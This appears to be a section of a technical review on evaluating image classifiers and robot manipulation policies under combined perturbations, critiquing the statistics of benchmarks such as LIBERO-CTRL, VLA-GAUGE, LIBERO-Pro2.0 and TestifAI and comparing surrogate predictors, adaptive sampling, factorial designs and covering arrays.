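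With the policy's clean success rate of 97.1%, all 15 gaps are negative, between −0.004 and −0.016. The denominator makes these gaps hard to interpret. Background with noise and starting pose with noise both have a gap of about −0.012, but the joint success rate is 12 points below the product rule for one pair and under seven points below it for the other. The table therefore gives the difference between the measured joint rate and the product rule in percentage points.

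| | Background | Lighting | Camera | Starting pose | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | −6.4 | −3.5 | −6.4 | −4.5 | −8.3 |
| Background | | −5.4 | −12.9 | −4.6 | −12.1 |
| Lighting | | | −8.8 | −3.4 | −6.5 |
| Camera | | | | −4.0 | −5.5 |
| Starting pose | | | | | −6.6 |

The average is −6.6 points. Changing the background is the mildest perturbation by itself, lowering the success rate from 97% to 86%, but it is in the two pairs with the largest effects. A tester who left it out of the combined tests because it seemed harmless would have missed both pairs.

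### How firm the negative values are

All 15 values would be negative even if the policy never failed on clean runs, so the sign doesn't depend on the exact clean rate. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the sign either, because they raise the joint rate above the product rule's prediction. For example, if perturbations never cause failure on half the tasks and always cause it on the other half, both single rates and the joint rate are 50% of the clean rate, while the product rule predicts 25%.

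In Fei and colleagues' chi-squared tests, 12 of the 15 pairs are statistically significant at the 5% level. The other three all involve lighting. The tests use only the numbers of successful runs, which reduces their statistical power. Including the failed runs makes all 15 pairs significant if the runs are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because 2,000 runs on 40 tasks repeat each task many times, and repeats of one task tend to succeed or fail together.

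The choice of scale matters more. If we assume that losses add, eight of the 15 interaction effects become positive. For the camera and starting pose together, adding the losses predicts a success rate just below zero, but the robot succeeded in 19% of runs. If we assume that odds multiply, all 15 effects are positive. Fei and colleagues conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable", but their data support the narrower claim that this policy fails more often under pairs of perturbations than it would if failures were independent.

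They attribute the effect to entangled representations inside the network, which they did not measure. The margin model from the discussion of software failures, in which weak perturbations add up, would be a simpler explanation. The success rates are consistent with both explanations.

### The same starting state under every condition

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, designed an experiment to test whether the runs that fail under a pair of perturbations are the ones that had already failed under one of them alone. Success rates for whole conditions cannot show this, so their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, follows individual starting states through every condition.

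The experiment perturbs six *axes*: the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the arm's movements and the wording of the instruction. Most axes bundle several changes. The image-quality axis, for instance, covers noise, two kinds of blur and JPEG compression. A "single" perturbation in this experiment may therefore already combine more than one perturbation family.

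The experiment uses ten randomly drawn starting states for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks and assigns each state a fixed setting on every axis, giving 400 matched cases. The policy attempts each case seven times, once with each axis alone and once with all six together, using the same settings throughout. On every axis except wording, which has no natural measure of strength, the ten settings at each of the three severity levels are equally far from normal but differ in direction. For example, one setting may mostly rotate the camera, while another may mostly move it back.

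Seven conditions with 400 cases each make 2,800 runs per severity level and 8,400 across all three levels. Adding 2,000 unperturbed runs brings the total to 10,400 per policy and 62,400 for the six policies, which range from 680,000 to 7.5 billion parameters.

### Shared vulnerability and joint effect

Sawada and Kasahara compare three success rates. Let $Y_a(x)$ be 1 if the policy succeeds on case $x$ under axis $a$ alone, and 0 if it fails, and let $S_a$ be the average of $Y_a$ over all cases. The *independence prediction* is the product of the six single rates. The *conjunction* is the share of cases that succeed under every axis separately:

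$$S_{\text{indep}} = \prod_{a=1}^{6} S_a, \qquad S_{\text{conj}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\prod_{a=1}^{6} Y_a(x)$$

The *simultaneous success rate*, $S_{\text{sim}}$, is the share that succeed with all six axes active. The difference between the measured and the predicted rate then splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}})}_{D} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}})}_{I}$$

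$D$ measures shared vulnerability. It is positive if the axes tend to cause failures on the same cases, and the analyst can calculate it from the single runs alone. $I$ is the joint effect, the change that appears only when the axes are active together.

The illustration has six imaginary cases and six axes. Three of the axes cause one failure each, on different cases, and the other three cause none. The independence prediction is $(5/6)^3 = 0.58$, but only three of the six cases survive every axis when the axes are applied singly, so the conjunction is 0.50 and $D$ is −0.08. If only two cases succeed under all six axes together, the simultaneous rate is 0.33 and $I$ is −0.17.

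In the real data, $D$ is positive at all severities for the five plotted policies. This is partly because the independence prediction does not correct for the clean success rate. One policy, SmolVLA, completes only 76% of unperturbed runs. Six perturbations with no effect would each leave its success rate at 76%, and the product would be about 19%. If the same cases failed every time, the conjunction would still be 76%, and $D$ would be about +57 points. A positive $D$ shows that failures fall on the same cases, but some of those cases may be hard even without perturbation.

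### Emergent failures and compensated successes

$I$ is the share of *compensated successes* minus the share of *emergent failures*, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. A compensated success is a case that fails under at least one axis alone but succeeds under all six together. An emergent failure is a case that succeeds under every axis alone but fails under all six together. The table shows the numbers of cases, out of 400, for some of the policies and severity levels, calculated from Sawada and Kasahara's percentages.

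| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Cases that change | $I$ in points | 95% interval for $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 54 | 55 | 27.25% | +0.25 | −6.0 to +6.5 |
| UniVLA, mild | 66 | 50 | 29.0% | −4.0 | −10.0 to +2.3 |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 39 | 35 | 18.5% | −1.0 | includes zero |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, medium | 81 | 53 | 33.5% | −7.0 | −13.5 to −0.5 |
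| VLA-JEPA, medium | 91 | 47 | 34.5% | −11.0 | −19.5 to −2.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT is the clearest example, since more than a quarter of its cases changed outcome while its average hardly moved. For UniVLA, 29% of cases changed while the average fell by four points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. VLA-JEPA had the highest share of changed cases in the experiment, at 34.5%. These changes matter to a tester who uses the single-perturbation tests to decide which situations are safe, but not to one who only wants to know how often the robot succeeds.

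At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed in 52 of the 400 joint runs, and 39 of these failures (75%) were emergent. That share is high largely because the policy had passed all six single tests in 352 cases (88%). If the joint failures had been spread randomly across the cases, about 88% of them would have been emergent. The policy failed the joint test in 11% of the cases where it had passed all six single tests, and in 27% of those where it had failed at least one. The single tests therefore help predict which cases will fail the joint test, but passing all six does not guarantee passing the joint test.

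### How much is chance

Three of the six policies, including VLA-JEPA and $\pi_{0.5}$, choose their movements partly at random, so the same case may succeed once and fail the next time. This randomness creates compensated successes even if no perturbation offsets another, because a case has six chances to fail in the single runs and only one in the joint run. VLA-JEPA fails in 2.4% of unperturbed runs. If it failed by chance at that rate in every condition, about 14% of cases would fail at least one of the six single runs, and nearly all of these would count as compensated successes. Only about 2% of cases would be emergent failures. Chance at that rate could therefore account for all 35 compensated successes, but not for the 39 emergent failures, which are nearly 10% of the cases.

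Sawada and Kasahara repeated all the perturbed runs of these three policies with a new random seed. The share of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 percentage points and that of compensated successes by at most 2.75. The rates are therefore stable, but this doesn't rule out chance, because random failures also occur at a stable rate. A better check would use the same data to count how many cases change outcome between the two runs of the same joint condition. If nearly as many change there as between the single and joint conditions, the "emergent" failures are mostly due to chance.

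The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are better evidence because neither policy chooses its movements at random. Some of their cases may still be borderline, where any small change would alter the outcome.

Chance tends to raise $I$ because it produces more compensated successes than emergent failures, so clearly negative values are more convincing than positive ones. The interval for $I$ excluded zero in ten of the 18 combinations of policy and severity. In the repeat, the value for $\pi_{0.5}$ at medium severity shrank from −7 to −3 points, and a positive value for SmolVLA at medium severity was no longer distinguishable from zero. The negative values for VLA-JEPA at medium and high severity persisted.

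### What six perturbations at once cannot show

Sawada and Kasahara point out that the joint condition in LIBERO-CTRL always has all six axes active, so an emergent failure could come from any two of them or from any larger group. Running all 15 pairs of axes on the 400 cases would take 6,000 more runs per policy and severity level. Running all 56 combinations of two to five axes would take 22,400 more.

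It would be cheaper to examine only the emergent failures. For VLA-JEPA's 39 at mild severity, switching off one axis at a time takes 234 runs. If a case succeeds once the camera is back in its normal position, the camera was necessary for the failure. (For a policy that acts partly at random, each of these runs needs several repeats.)

One perturbation can also mask the effects of others in the joint condition. The smallest policy, PredVLA, fails on almost every case when the instruction is reworded, and its joint success rate is at most 1.2%. It has almost no successes left that the other five axes could turn into failures, so its small number of changed cases doesn't show that its results combine predictably. UniVLA's success rate drops to 3.8% under the strongest camera changes alone, so combining them with other perturbations also reveals little.

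### Combinations chosen because they do damage

LIBERO-Plus tested every pair of its six perturbations, and LIBERO-CTRL tested all of its axes together. With more perturbations, researchers have to select which combinations to test. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched for harmful ones. Its framework has 33 adjustable properties, such as image shift, the size of the target object and noise in the arm's movements, with 268 settings in total.

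The researchers first tested every perturbation setting alone on 18 scenes with two reference policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and DeepThinkVLA. They built 7 combinations of broad categories (visual, spatial and control) and 15 more detailed ones from the most sensitive settings. They discarded any combination that reduced both policies' performance to zero, then picked the most damaging remaining one for each number of categories. They ranked combinations by a harmonic mean, so a combination had to harm both policies to rank highly. They then ran 12 policies on 270 scenes under the three selected combinations, with 50 runs for each scene.

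The results are *R-Scores*, which measure how much of its unperturbed performance a policy retains, with 100 meaning no loss.

| Categories | Perturbations combined | Average R-Score | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16.5 | 52.4 (X-VLA) |
| 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 17.7 ($\pi_{0.5}$) |
| 3 | 8 | 2.9 | 7.7 (GR00T1.5) |

The average over all three is 9.3. It estimates the effect of combinations near the worst end of the range, because the procedure selects for the greatest damage short of total failure. A randomly chosen combination would probably do less harm. The selection also favours combinations that happened to be damaging on those 18 scenes, and it reflects the weaknesses of two policies. X-VLA, which was not one of them, kept half its performance under the first combination and almost none under the other two.

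Xiao and colleagues observe that performance falls as the combinations span more categories. But the number of perturbations also doubles at each step, which alone could produce the decline. If each perturbation independently left 70% of performance intact, two would leave 49%, four would leave 24% and eight would leave 6%, even with no interaction between them. Separating the two explanations would require combinations with equal numbers of perturbations from one, two and three categories.

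The main results can't be used to calculate an interaction effect for the 12 policies, because only the two reference policies were tested with single perturbations, and only on 18 scenes. Those tests suggest that single perturbations explain much of the loss. In the screening, a combination drawn only from the control category, which the selection rule limits to one perturbation, reduced $\pi_{0.5}$ to 34.8 and DeepThinkVLA to 15.5.

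The scores are also harder to interpret because the policies' success rates are low even without perturbation. The scenes are new to the policies, which complete only 22% of them on average. One policy, Nora, completes 6.6%, so its R-Score of about 10 under the first two combinations means it succeeds in less than 1% of runs.

### Training on a combination

Xiao and colleagues also trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on successful runs under the combination of four perturbations. On scenes absent from the training data, its robustness score under that combination rose by 31.8 points. Training on Fei and colleagues' single-perturbation data raised the score by only 10.9 points, although that dataset contains more successful runs.

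This comparison can't establish that a policy has to be trained on perturbations together to cope with them together, because it also changes which perturbations are in the training data. The four perturbations were the size of the target object, noise in the arm's movements, a shifted image and a vertical change of the camera. Fei and colleagues' training data vary the camera and add noise to the image but don't include noise in the arm's movements. The policy trained on these data may have improved less because it had never been trained on some of the perturbations, either alone or combined. Training on the same four perturbations one at a time would show what the combination itself contributes. Mason and colleagues' classifiers were similarly trained on exactly the changes that were later combined in testing.

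### A collapse to one task in eight

The largest drops appear in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which defines 22 perturbations that are in place before the robot starts and 20 that occur while it is working. It tests policies on eight of LIBERO's tasks. It evaluates combinations using the *weakest-single gap*, which is the success rate under the combined perturbations minus the lowest success rate under any one of them alone. According to the paper, a negative gap does not prove an interaction. For example, if a policy succeeds 95% of the time without perturbations and 70% of the time under each of two perturbations alone, independent failures would give a joint success rate of 52% and a gap of −18 points.

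However, independent failures fall far short of explaining its main examples. The table shows one of these examples, which pairs the benchmark's perturbations S09 and S13. One changes the task conditions, the other changes the environment, and both are present from the start.

| Policy | S09 alone | S13 alone | Product rule | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 68% | 12.5% |
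| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 70.0% | 92.5% | 69% | 12.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5% | 86.7% | 69% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 80.3% | 91.2% | 75% | 9.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 89% | 12.9% |

Two other combinations give almost the same results, between 10.0% and 12.9% for all five policies. Both include S09, and one is the other plus a third perturbation, so the three examples are not independent. The paper presents them as its key evidence, but there are 861 possible pairs and many more triples, so they show how bad a combination can be but not how often this happens.

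The combined scores are suspiciously similar. Five policies with different designs and very different scores under single perturbations all score close to 12.5%, which is what a policy would score if it always completed one of the eight tasks and never the others. The policies may share a weakness that affects seven of the tasks, or the combined perturbations may make those tasks impossible, for example by blocking an object or interfering with the check for success.

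The benchmark's human reviewers checked every perturbed task in six rounds, but they seem to have covered only single perturbations, since eight tasks with 42 perturbations each would give 336 test cases and they approved 335. To check the combined tasks, a person could steer the simulated arm through each one. If nobody can complete a task, low scores on it don't measure how good the policies are.

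Another result from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not fit this pattern. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 93% of clean runs and 94% of runs where the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning, so rewording alone does no harm. It succeeds in 65% of runs when a disturbance forces the robot to recover partway through the task. The product rule predicts about 66% for the two perturbations together, but the policy succeeds in only 17.5% of runs.

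## Predicting untested combinations from single and paired tests

Four perturbation families at six levels each give 1,296 configurations. TestifAI, the framework of Arif and colleagues, runs the 171 configurations with no perturbation, one or two, and predicts the scores of the other 1,125, which have three or four. They call the method *partial model tomography*, after the technique of reconstructing an object from its projections, as in a CT scan.

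Users choose the families and levels, and TestifAI runs the tests and trains a predictor on the results. Users can then ask for the average score over any region of the space. For example, with three families at six levels, 111 of the 216 configurations match the query "zoom above 2, or brightness 5 with blur 1". TestifAI has measured 34 of them and predicts the other 77. The average weights every configuration equally, so it equals the accuracy to expect in use only if all 111 occur equally often in use.

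### Testing for independence

If perturbations act independently, the product rule is enough and nobody needs to train a predictor. Arif and colleagues propose checking this assumption on the pairs with a chi-squared test:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\sigma} \frac{(\hat r_\sigma - r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma(1-r_\sigma)/N}$$

Here $\hat r_\sigma$ is the score measured on $N$ images and $r_\sigma$ is the product of the single scores. Each term divides the squared deviation by its expected value from chance alone, so under independence the term averages about 1. Three families have 75 isolated pairs, so under independence the sum should be near 75 and exceed 96 only one time in twenty.

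In this form, the test can reject independence when it holds, because it uses the product rule without correcting for the clean score. With 1,000 images and the driving-scene detector's clean score of 82.2%, a single pair of perturbations that have no effect adds about 98 to the sum, which is more than the limit for all 75 pairs. A smaller problem is that the formula treats the predictions as exact, although each single score is an estimate and enters ten of the 75 products.

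With many images, the test also detects deviations too small to matter. If the product rule predicts 0.72 for every pair and is off by one percentage point each time, 10,000 images give a sum of about 450. The test then strongly rejects a rule that is accurate enough for most purposes, so the size of the deviations is more useful than whether the test rejects the rule. Arif and colleagues do not report this test's result for any of their tasks, and their predictor does not depend on it.

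Perturbations that are independent in every pair may not be independent when all three are combined. Arif and colleagues write that three pairwise independent perturbations are likely to be independent together "under realistic scenarios", but the margin model from the discussion of software failures is a counterexample. Suppose rain, blur and fog each reduce a network's margin by 3 points, and that 10% of images have a margin below 3, 9% between 3 and 6, and 81% above 6. Each perturbation alone then scores 0.90 and each pair 0.81, as the product rule predicts. For all three, the rule predicts 0.73, but the true score is the share of images with a margin above 9, which could be anything from 0 to 0.81.

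### What the random forest can predict

TestifAI's predictor is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts configurations into groups using yes/no questions such as "is blur above 2?" and predicts the share of correct answers in each group. The training data contain one row for every image in every measured configuration, giving the severity levels and whether the network was right. The forest gets no information about the image, so it can predict how many images the network will get wrong but not which ones.

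Random forests normally train each tree on a different random sample of the data, so that the trees' errors partly cancel out. Arif and colleagues turned off this sampling and let every tree consider every family at every step. The 100 trees should therefore be nearly identical, so the forest should behave much like a single tree.

A tree that predicts by averaging measured scores can't predict a score below the lowest one in its training data, and neither can a forest that averages such trees. Suppose a network scores 0.70 under each of three full-strength perturbations alone, and the perturbations act independently. The product rule then correctly predicts 0.49 for each pair and 0.34 for all three together. If 0.49 is the lowest score measured, the forest predicts at least 0.49 for the triple, which is too high by about 15 points or more.

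Another simple formula uses the pairs as well. It assumes that pair effects multiply and that a third perturbation adds nothing new:

$$\hat r_{123} = \frac{r_0\, r_{12}\, r_{13}\, r_{23}}{r_1\, r_2\, r_3}$$

This formula also gives 0.34 in the example, but it can be badly wrong. If all three perturbations cause failures on the same half of the images, all single and paired scores are 0.5 and the formula predicts a perfect 1.0. The forest would predict 0.5, which is much more plausible. Neither method is always better, so it would be useful to compare them on real data. Arif and colleagues tried other learned predictors, such as gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks, but they report no comparison with a simple formula.

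*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) compares eight methods for predicting the effects of switching off several genes at once. It finds that specialised neural networks do not consistently beat adding up the single-gene effects when the combination is new. Genes may combine differently from image filters, but the result shows that a low prediction error does not prove that a model has learned interactions.

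It is also easy to mistake pair effects for three-way effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests language models under all 27 combinations of three kinds of prompt constraint at three levels each. It defines the three-way interaction as the measured result minus the baseline and the three single effects:

$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_f + \Delta_p + \Delta_u)$$

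Suppose the baseline is 0.9, each constraint alone gives 0.8, each pair gives 0.6 and all three give 0.3. Adding the single effects predicts 0.6 for all three, so $I$ is −0.3. Each pair is already 0.1 below its own additive prediction of 0.7, and these three shortfalls add up to the full 0.3. A tester who had run the pairs could therefore have predicted the result for all three exactly. TestifAI fails only if the three constraints together have an effect beyond their single and pair effects, and the formula for $I$ does not separate out that effect.

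### Accuracy on five tasks

Arif and colleagues ran every configuration on every input to check the predictions. Their five tasks are recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, detecting objects in driving scenes, recognising traffic signs, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The text perturbations are synonyms, typing errors, contractions and, in the four-family version, punctuation.

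With three families, all errors for the photographs and the text were within 0.05. More than 90% of the errors across the 216 configurations were within 0.1. But the forest had trained on 91 of these configurations. If all the larger errors fell on the other 125, which were all triples, up to 17% of the triples could be off by more than 0.1.

The queries also average measured configurations with predicted ones, which makes the forest's errors look smaller. Arif and colleagues used twelve queries, eight of which divide the space into equal regions of 27 configurations, according to whether each family is at levels 0 to 2 or 3 to 5. The mildest region has 19 measured configurations and eight predicted ones. If the forest were wrong by 10 points on all eight, the region's average would be off by about three points. The same error on every triple would change the average over the whole space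 by less than six points.

The most severe region, with all three families at level 3 or above, is the fairest test because it contains only triples. Its prediction error reached 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. The paper's summary gives an aggregate error of less than 7%, which must be an average of some kind if both figures are right. Predictions with an 11-point error are accurate enough to rank regions by how dangerous they are, but not to show that a system meets a limit of, say, 80%.

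The paper contradicts itself on whether the forest predicted too high or too low. It defines the error as the predicted score minus the true one, so a positive error means that the prediction was too high, but it then describes a positive error as pessimistic, an underestimate of robustness. The forest cannot predict below its lowest measured score, which suggests that its predictions for severe triples would more often be too high, the more dangerous kind of error.

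The forest's predictions did not come from low-order tests alone, because Arif and colleagues chose its settings by their error on a held-out set of real three-way results. A user who runs only singles and pairs has no such set and would have to assume that the same settings suit another network. The advantage is probably modest, since there were only a few settings to choose.

Another limit is that every configuration uses the same images. The digit task has 910,000 training rows but only 10,000 different images. The predicted and true scores are both based on these images, so an unusually easy set raises both, and the measured prediction error does not reflect this effect. For the driving detector, which has 1,000 images, a score near 0.8 has a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way. When a prediction is applied to new images, this sampling error adds to the forest's own error.

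Even a perfectly predicted average does not determine the outcomes for individual inputs, because some can improve while others worsen and the changes cancel out, as in Sawada and Kasahara's robot experiment.

### Singles and pairs against a random selection

Arif and colleagues also tested whether singles and pairs are the best configurations to train on. They trained one forest on tests taken in order, with singles before pairs and pairs before triples, and another on the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole space. They varied the size of the training set from 10% to 100% of the space and repeated each run ten times. The forest trained on the ordered tests had a lower squared error with both three and four families.

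This is good evidence for starting with simple tests. It is also somewhat surprising, because a random selection of 91 of the 216 configurations contains about 53 triples, so the second forest had trained on examples of what it had to predict. The comparison is not quite equal, because each forest was tested on the configurations it had not trained on. After 91 ordered tests only triples remain, while a random selection leaves a mixture. Triples have lower and more varied scores, so this probably put the ordered selection at a disadvantage, if anything. Testing both forests on one fixed set of triples would resolve this.

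Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI may misjudge robustness if a network has three-way effects that singles and pairs do not reveal. They propose also running a modest number of triples, which reduced the error in the four-family experiment, and leave automatically detecting when this is necessary to future work. A tester can already check the predictions by running a few triples. If 25 randomly chosen triples all score within 0.1 of their predictions, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 11% of all triples differ from their predictions by more than 0.1.

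### Early stopping

Skipping the triples saves 58% of the network runs with three families, since 125 of the 216 configurations are triples. TestifAI saves more by not always using every image. It runs the images in batches of 100, records the score of each batch, and stops when three successive changes are all smaller than 0.005. Arif and colleagues report these numbers of runs:

| Task | Everything | Singles and pairs | With early stopping | Total saving |
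|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 600,000 | 73% |
| Photographs | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 845,000 | 62% |
| Driving scenes | 216,000 | 90,000 | 58,000 | 73% |
| Traffic signs | 2.7 million | 1.1 million | 458,000 | 83% |
| Text | 108,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 58% |

(The paper gives 1,000 question pairs for the text task, but 108,000 runs over 216 configurations means 500.)

The score of a batch of 100 moves in steps of 0.01, so a change below 0.005 means no change. As printed, the stopping rule therefore stops testing only when four batches in a row have exactly the same number of correct answers. Four batches match by chance about 4% of the time when the true score is 99%, but only about 0.1% of the time when it is 90%. So early stopping works mainly where the network gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, which would explain why it saved so little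 on the photographs.

A fixed sample would be simpler and require fewer runs. As calculated earlier, about 1,070 images give a margin of three points. Using that many for each of the 91 digit configurations would take about 97,000 runs, compared with 600,000 under early stopping. The scores would be less precise, but three points is small compared with an error of up to 11.

### Letting the results choose the next test

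TestifAI fixes its list of tests in advance, whereas *adaptive sampling* uses the results so far to choose each new test. Adaptive sampling usually relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar configurations have similar scores. For every untested configuration $c$, the model gives a predicted score $\mu(c)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(c)$, which grows with distance from the tested configurations.

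Nguyen and Gupta (2024), in *Few-shot Algorithm Assurance*, used this to find the combinations under which a classifier's accuracy stays above a threshold $h$. The next test is the configuration with the highest value of

$$q(c) = 1.96\,\sigma(c) - |\mu(c) - h|$$

This favours configurations that are uncertain or close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, a configuration with a predicted score of 0.84 and an uncertainty of 0.03 gets a value of 0.05. A configuration with a predicted score of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.10 gets −0.15, because it would almost certainly fail. After the last test, the method accepts a configuration only if $\mu(c) - 2\sigma(c)$ is at least the threshold $h$.

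Nguyen and Gupta combined rotation, zoom, two directions of shift, and brightness. They measured 400 configurations, predicted the results for 3,125 others on a regular grid, and checked those predictions against measured scores. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the acceptable configurations and rarely accepts a bad one. On small colour photographs, their method scored 0.91, against 0.86 for the best of the ordinary classifiers trained on random configurations. On pictures of clothing, it scored 0.66 against 0.35. An earlier paper, *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), had applied the same kind of search to a digit classifier under zoom, rotation and shear.

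In *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion*, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2024) combined darkness and rain with rotation, zoom and two shifts. They measured 600 configurations and checked their predictions on 4,096, of which only 2% to 5% were acceptable, depending on the dataset. On the colour photographs, random sampling found 27 acceptable configurations among its 600 and adaptive sampling found 130, but the F1 score rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. If a method with a score of 0.76 wrongly accepts as many combinations as it wrongly rejects, about a quarter of those it accepts are unacceptable, which is too many for a safety decision. The rotations went up to 90 degrees, which may be why acceptable combinations were scarce, so we can infer little from that scarcity about rain in the dark.

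Adaptive sampling is most attractive when each test is slow. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a real robot arm on three tasks. They varied the object's position (121 places on the table), the table's height (three) and the camera's viewpoint (three). After excluding positions the arm could not reach or where objects would overlap, they ran all 2,331 remaining configurations once each. They could then replay different sampling strategies on the recorded results, starting with 30 random trials and stopping at 100.

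Adaptive strategies typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the lowest average error that random selection achieved within 100 trials. One trial takes about a minute, so this saves 20 to 40 minutes per task. Liao and colleagues call random testing a strong baseline, and they could tell which of their six adaptive variants was best only after testing. They expect adaptive selection to help more when there are more factors. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) extends the approach to several policies and tasks and accounts for the resources each experiment requires.

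In Liao and colleagues' data, the loss from changing the viewpoint and table height together was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which is encouraging for prediction from simple tests. But the new height differed by only an inch from the heights used in training, so the result may be due to how mild the change was. In LIBERO-Plus, where the changes were often severe, pairs did worse than the product rule predicted.

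Adaptive methods also depend on accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty, which are hard to get for new combinations. If the surrogate model's prediction for a triple is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, the method will not select that triple for testing. In the gene experiments, disagreement among several trained networks was a weaker and less consistent sign of bad predictions than a measure that separates the known single effects from the interactions a model adds.

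### Fractional factorial designs

Statisticians have long estimated pair effects without isolating the pairs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses such a design for five on/off choices in training small language models. Suppose the five switches are night, rain, blur, fog and noise, with $x = +1$ for on and $x = -1$ for off. The design keeps the 16 of the 32 configurations for which

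$$x_{\text{night}}\, x_{\text{rain}}\, x_{\text{blur}}\, x_{\text{fog}}\, x_{\text{noise}} = +1$$

Five of these 16 configurations have one active perturbation, ten have three, and one has all five. From the 16 scores, an analyst can estimate the overall average, five single effects and ten pair effects. Testing clean images, each perturbation alone and each pair alone also takes 16 configurations, but the factorial design uses all 16 scores for every estimate. This halves the standard error of a pair effect. Matching that precision with the other set of tests would take four times as many images.

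In all 16 configurations, $x_{\text{night}}x_{\text{rain}}$ equals $x_{\text{blur}}x_{\text{fog}}x_{\text{noise}}$, so the data can't separate the effect of night with rain from the three-way effect of blur, fog and noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* therefore warns that its pair estimates are valid only if the higher-order effects are small. Testing each pair in isolation does not require this assumption, because the other perturbations are absent.

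In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), 96 factorial experiments identified a factor, and its interaction with another, that changing one factor at a time had missed. They also gave confidence intervals about a third narrower, with slightly fewer experiments. The data were simulated, so the example shows how the method works but not how common such interactions are. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes a design that chooses combinations at random, with a dose for each factor that determines whether the result resembles a full or a fractional design.

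### Estimates and guarantees

*Combinatorial Testing for Software* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2013) describes combinatorial testing as an adaptation of this statistical tradition. The adaptation changes the aim from estimating scores to checking whether the tested configurations work. According to JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), a guide to a statistics program, covering arrays suit systems where a run typically either succeeds or fails and repeating it gives the same result. A single run is then enough to show whether that configuration works. A surrogate instead estimates a *response surface*, which is the score at every point of the space, including untested points.

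For TestifAI's three families at six levels, a covering array can cover every pair in 36 tests, compared with TestifAI's 91. In one such array, 20 of the 36 tests have all three perturbations active, so the tester observes 20 triples directly. TestifAI tests none but estimates all 125. Covering every triple would take all 216 configurations, so with only three families, a covering array of strength 3 saves no tests.

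With six families at five levels, the comparison looks different:

| Design | Configurations | Triples of active perturbations tried |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, singles and isolated pairs | 265 | 0 of 1,280 |
| Covering array of strength 3 | 125 | 1,280 of 1,280 |

A surrogate would have to use the 265 tests to predict results for 15,360 other configurations, with up to six active perturbations. Arif and colleagues tested their predictions only on combinations of up to four perturbations. The covering array takes fewer than half as many tests and includes every triple, but it gives no estimate for the remaining 15,500 configurations.

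The choice between a surrogate and a covering array depends on which failures the tester wants to catch. If scores fall smoothly as perturbations accumulate, a surrogate can describe the whole space from a few tests. If one triple scores 0.10 where the surrogate predicts 0.70, the error changes the average over 125 triples by only about 0.005, and the single and paired tests may show no sign of the failure. A covering array of strength 3 always includes that triple, and the test containing it will score badly unless another perturbation offsets the damage.

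A tester can also use the 125-row array built from parabolas to check a surrogate trained on the 265 simple tests. One row of the array is the clean image, and the other 124 have at least four active perturbations. Adding those 124 to the simple tests makes 389 configurations, which cover every triple with 2.5% of the space. The tester trains the surrogate on the 265, predicts the scores of the 124 and compares the predictions with the measured scores. A row that scores far below its prediction is a reason to look for an interaction of three or more perturbations. If all the predictions are close, the tester has evidence that the surrogate also works for four, five and six perturbations.
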